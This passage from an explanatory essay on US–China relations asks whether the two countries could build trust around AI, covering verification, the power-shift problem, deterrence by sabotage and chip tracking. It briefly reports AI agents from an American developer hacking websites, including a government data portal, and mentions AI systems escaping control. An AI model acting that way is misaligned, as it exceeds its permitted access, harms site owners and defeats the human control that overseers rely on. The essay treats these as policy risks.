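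Verified defence might also lead to trust. Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other's nuclear plants when they still had reason for doubt, and Adler and Barnett found that verification tends to matter less as officials come to know one another. But Kydd's reasoning about concessions suggests that trust would grow more slowly with AI-built defences. If these defences made conquest hopeless, a greedy state would have little to lose by joining the agreement, so other states would learn little about its aims from its signature.

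The method of inspection may also affect whether countries come to trust each other. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors work in each other's plants and get to know their counterparts. A sealed computer that gives only a yes-or-no result protects secrets better, but it gives officials much less reason to meet, and two countries could rely on it for decades without trusting each other more.

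## Could the United States and China form one?

On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not trying to strangle China or change its regime. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he also insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific. Even if the motive is defensive, a balance that favours the United States does not favour China. Members of a security community do not demand such a balance against each other, as Denmark and Sweden illustrate.

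### Is the rivalry a security dilemma at all?

Reassurance can end a rivalry between two states that want only safety, but it achieves less if one of them wants something the other refuses to give up. In his 2001 article "Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?", Jervis saw a security dilemma in much of the arms race but doubted that one lay at the root of the conflict, because neither superpower would have settled for the status quo. Each thought it could not be safe in the long run while the other's social system flourished. Inspections and defensive weapons cannot end such a conflict unless the states' aims also change, as Soviet aims did under Gorbachev.

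The United States and China seem closer to accepting each other's systems than the United States and the Soviet Union were. In September the two governments promised each other "respect", which the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, defined as accepting each other's social system, territorial integrity and core interests (Wang Qi, 2026, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*). Such promises are easy to make, and *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Beijing's talk of "strategic stability" as partly a way to buy time. But neither government is trying to convert the other's allies, as both superpowers did during the Cold War.

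Taiwan is different because China would claim the island even if it felt perfectly safe. In May Xi Jinping warned Donald Trump that disagreement over Taiwan could lead to conflict, according to The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026). China behaves like a greedy state towards Taiwan, although it regards the island as already its own. A security dilemma makes this worse, because the Chinese forces that deter a declaration of independence could also invade, and the American weapons that deter an invasion could also encourage independence. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) records Trump saying in Shenzhen in November that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. That may ease Chinese fears, but China would still claim the island.

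AI comes nearer to a pure security dilemma. Even if neither government has hostile aims, each can fear what the other could do with a large lead, and a model that finds flaws in its owner's software can also find them in a rival's. Rendall and colleagues think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They also quote Trump saying that whoever wins AI wins, and a 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project from a commission that advises Congress. Chinese planners who take these statements literally have a reason to start their own programme, which would create the race the Americans had expected.

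### The past cases as a yardstick

| Condition | In the past cases | United States and China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and trade | Trade mostly grew after rivals stopped preparing for war | Large but shrinking, with new limits on chips |
| Shared identity | Strong in Scandinavia, weak between the United States and Mexico | Weak, with different political systems |
| Institutions | Courts and arbitrators early, most others late | Several new forums, none able to settle a dispute |
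| Protector or common enemy | Both in Western Europe, neither in North America after 1871 | No protector, and a possible common danger in AI itself |
| Readiness to yield | Britain gave way to the United States repeatedly | Small concessions, easy to reverse |
| Time | At least a decade, usually several | Possibly less than a decade before AI shifts power sharply |

Trade is weaker than the table suggests. By US Census Bureau figures, goods trade between the two countries fell from about $580 billion in 2024 to about $415 billion in 2025. In September the two leaders backed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, together about a seventh of the 2025 total. The list in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints the White House account, includes fish, cosmetics and car seats. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. On 16 November, the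 US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips rented in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. Copeland would worry less about the volume of trade than about each side expecting less of the trade it most needs.

The two countries also have little identity in common. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that Xi stressed their different histories, cultures and social systems in September. In a Pew survey in spring 2025, 77 per cent of Americans viewed China unfavourably and a third called it an enemy, though both figures had fallen over the previous year. The leaders did recall that their countries had fought side by side in the Second World War, the sort of story Kupchan found in the last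 of his phases. But each government used it for its own purposes. Wang Yi then warned against a resurgence of militarism, which in Chinese diplomacy usually means Japan, an American ally, while the White House went on to praise America's forward military presence in Asia.

China's political system adds a practical problem, because Americans cannot check what Beijing says about its intentions against an opposition or a free press. Few Chinese officials, meanwhile, can be sure which of the many views in American politics will guide the next government.

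Institutions linking the two countries are growing quickly. The governments now have a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, their navies met in Shanghai in November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, and their commanders have resumed talks after a two-year freeze. But none of these bodies can rule on a dispute, and courts and arbitrators were the institutions that helped earlier rivals most. China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, and the United States ignored a World Court judgment over Nicaragua in 1986. Nuclear arms control is weaker still. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February, with no successor that includes China (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026). In Shenzhen the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release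 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

No third country is strong enough to protect the United States or China from the other, as the United States protected France. A common threat is easier to imagine. Both governments worry about biological weapons and AI agents that escape control, and Adler and Barnett would count either as a reason to coordinate. But unlike the Soviet threat, a dangerous AI system would probably belong to one of the two countries, and an accident with it could set them against each other.

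Of the conditions for a security community, the United States and China may be furthest from meeting readiness to yield. When Britain withdrew its garrison from Quebec in 1871, Canada faced no imminent attack. An American withdrawal from Japan or South Korea would leave behind allies who think an attack is possible. The equivalent for China would be to renounce force over Taiwan, which no Chinese leader has been willing to do. Each country could quickly reverse the concessions it has made so far, such as American licences for some chip exports and China's suspension of its ban on exporting certain metals.

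Time is also short. Argentina and Brazil, the quickest of the earlier pairs, took twelve years to go from settling their dispute over dams to inspecting each other's nuclear plants. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AI to match humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade.

### What the two governments have agreed on AI

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any use of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi went further in Washington in September 2026, when they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese account still uses the term "artificial intelligence".

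An incident channel meets a real need. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that OpenAI, an American AI developer, acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. It quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could show that a similar break-in against the other was not deliberate. The channel's value depends on details the governments have not published, such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

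The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced the most ambitious promise, but also the least formal. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. The Chinese summary says only that AI should stay under human control. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide about life and death"), a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how anyone would monitor the promise.

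None of this has slowed the competition. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump can approve the talks because he is confident in that lead, which fits Kupchan's finding that the stronger side usually moves first. But Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

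### Why a promise may not outlast a lead

Even if the United States sincerely promised never to use advanced AI to dominate China, China would have reason to doubt that the promise would bind a much stronger America. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large shift in power can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other.

A made-up example shows why. Two states dispute something worth 100, 20 of it in the next few years and 80 afterwards. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything and loses 10 by fighting, so war is worth 40 to each. If they wait, one state will become so strong that the other's chance of winning drops to one in ten. The declining state could then get at most a tenth of the 80, or 8. Even if the rising state hands over all of the first 20, the declining state gets no more than 28 by keeping the peace, so it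 attacks. Both would do better if the rising state could commit to handing over 45 in total, but once it was strong it would have no reason to keep that promise.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this to AI. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as states, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They worry that a rival might start a preventive war, attacking American AI projects before the United States gained that advantage. The power shift problem, their name for the difficulty in Powell's example, is that a state's behavior while others can still punish it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not.

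In Kydd's terms, a government needs more trust to cooperate when the other side might gain a decisive advantage. The earlier threshold of 0.8 assumed a loss of 20 from trusting wrongly. If the loss could be 95, because the country might lose its independence, the threshold rises to 0.95.

Patell and Guest call the other difficulty type shift, meaning that a state's intentions can change. Suppose China is 90 per cent sure that the present American government is peaceful, but sees a 20 per cent chance that a hostile one will replace it before AI transforms the balance of power. Its confidence that America will be peaceful when it matters is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is below the threshold of 0.8. More reassurance from the present government cannot fix this, because even complete certainty about today's leaders would raise China's confidence only to 0.8, and it must exceed that.

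Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but intentions can change when leaders do. Trump has about two years left in office, and Xi is 73. Chinese planners also know from Greenland that an American president can begin to want territory that his predecessors did not. Patell and Guest add that power itself may change intentions, because officials who had never thought of dominating a rival might consider it once it became easy.

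### Making restraint believable

| Measure | What the United States might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Promise publicly to respect other states' sovereignty | A dominant state may stop caring about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | Pay a price now that it cannot recover | A state planning to dominate would gladly pay it to buy time |
| Instalment costs | Take on payments that continue whatever it does | The same |
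| Reducible costs | Put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its word | The assets may be worth less than domination |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Build AI that cannot or will not help to trample others | Hard to build and harder to prove |

The weakness of sunk-cost signals shows how far AI may depart from Kydd's model. In that model, concessions reassure because a peaceful state is more willing to make them than a greedy one. But a greedy state close to a decisive advantage has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful state does, so it would give up at least as much to appear restrained. Signals that change what a state can do later are therefore more useful than signals that only use up resources.

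Foreclosure guarantees would do this if they worked. One version would write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers' AI systems should behave. But developers cannot yet make systems reliably refuse certain requests, and anyone holding a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The guarantee would also have to carry over to every later system the model helped build. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for permanently setting an AI's principles could lock in bad ones and stop people from correcting mistakes.

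Patell and Guest's case for trying anyway rests on uncertainty. The United States could trample a rival only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States gains it, and it then chooses to use it that way. If China put each of these at 50 per cent, it would see a 12.5 per cent risk. Lowering the last figure to 30 per cent would cut the risk to 7.5 per cent, which might be enough to make a war not worth starting. An advantage might also be temporary, in which case restraint would only need to last until the rival caught up. Patell and Guest see regular diplomacy as a supplement to measures that demand more sacrifice. Talk demands little, but it provides fresh evidence about intentions each time governments change.

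This goal is more modest than trust, since China would only have to believe that America is unlikely to destroy it. The argument covers only American restraint, but Washington would want something from Beijing in return.

### A trust dilemma or a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful. They argue that America should not race to build superintelligence, even if two assumptions made by supporters of a race are true: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack data centres while it still could. A system able to defeat a great power's army could also destroy its owner if the owner lost control of it. Even if the owner kept control, the few people directing it might become too powerful for elections and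 courts to restrain.

If so, a government should prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, and would race only if it feared the other side would. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It is the Stag Hunt that Jervis used, in which good inspections can be enough to sustain mutual restraint.

Whether governments see the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose winning safely is worth 100, mutual restraint 60, and a race that ends in war or loss of control 0. If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing only if it thinks its chance of winning safely is above 60 per cent. A government that puts the danger at 20 per cent is therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one that puts it at 50 per cent is in a Stag Hunt. Washington's talk of keeping its lead suggests that it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma for now. A serious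 AI accident could move it to a Stag Hunt by raising its estimate of the danger, even if its goals stayed the same.

Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make a ban easier to verify. That was plausible for a secret government project, but it is less plausible when companies build the most capable systems and sell them to the public, because the same data centre can serve customers one month and train a more powerful model the next.

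### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states rely on a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to seize a decisive lead in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil its training runs, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. They suggest making this threat explicit and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to general war.

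Deterrence by threat of sabotage needs no trust, which suits two governments that have little. Beijing or Washington might also resort to sabotage anyway if either panicked. But sabotage would have to rest on a judgement about a rival's research, whereas nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that everyone can see. If intelligence agencies watched 20 large projects a year and had a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18 per cent in any year and 63 per cent over five years.

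The threat of sabotage would also weaken when it mattered most, since a state with a growing lead in AI would be getting better at defending its networks. Preparations for sabotage, such as gaining hidden access to the other side's power grid, look the same as preparations for war. Such deterrence might manage the security dilemma for some years, but would make it harder to dissolve.

### What each side could check

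Better information would help under either approach, by reducing false alarms in one and fear of cheating in the other. Patell and Guest note that a rival would need to be sure both that the AI systems it knows about are safe for it and that there are no others. Chips are the most useful thing to watch, because training the most capable systems takes many of them and a great deal of electricity.

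| What a government wants to know | How it could check | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips the other side has, and where | Factory and sales records, satellite images, chips that report their location | Smuggled chips or secret production |
| Whether a large training run is under way | Power use, and devices that record what the chips are doing | Work spread over many small sites, or methods that need fewer chips |
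| What a known model can do | Tests by both sides in a sealed facility | Abilities the testers fail to bring out, and later retraining |
| Whether a human controls military AI | Records opened after an incident | Nearly everything in wartime |

Checking a chip's location is the simplest of these. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing.

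The politics may be harder than the engineering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in chips made for the Chinese market, after American politicians had called for tracking features. Nvidia denied there were any. A check designed by one side looks like spying to the other. China is also replacing American chips with its own, and Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may legally buy. Any lasting arrangement would therefore need devices that both governments had designed and taken apart to inspect, perhaps attached to the cables between chips so that they worked with either country's hardware. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that hardware that directly enforces limits on AI might still take "several years" to develop.

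### Managing the dilemma first

Washington and Beijing could manage this security dilemma within a few years, but dissolving it would probably take decades and is very unlikely while China reserves the right to take Taiwan by force. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) similarly predicts that the two governments' current diplomacy will limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. Drexler's verified defences might make a managed peace much safer, but the two sides would have to build them during the years when they trust each other least.

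Some early steps taken by past rivals have close counterparts in AI, and none of them requires friendship:

- Washington and Beijing could give each other notice before training or releasing an unusually capable model, as Argentina and Brazil did before announcing that they could enrich uranium.
- AI testers could visit each other's laboratories before any formal inspection agency exists, as Sarney and Alfonsín visited each other's nuclear plants. This would build on the exchange of testing methods that Bessent has proposed.
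- A fixed timetable for the AI dialogue, like that of the Argentine-Brazilian nuclear committee, would help it survive the departure of Trump or Xi. Summits between the two men cannot do that.
- A limit on training runs could let each side keep its chips, much as the Rush-Bagot agreement let each side keep its old warships, so that neither would be helpless if the other cheated.

The incident channel should come first, because it is the least demanding step and an accident could happen at any time. Even that will take work. In September the two militaries promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum covers dangers that navies have understood for decades, yet officials were still negotiating it at the start of December, partly because the American government was divided.
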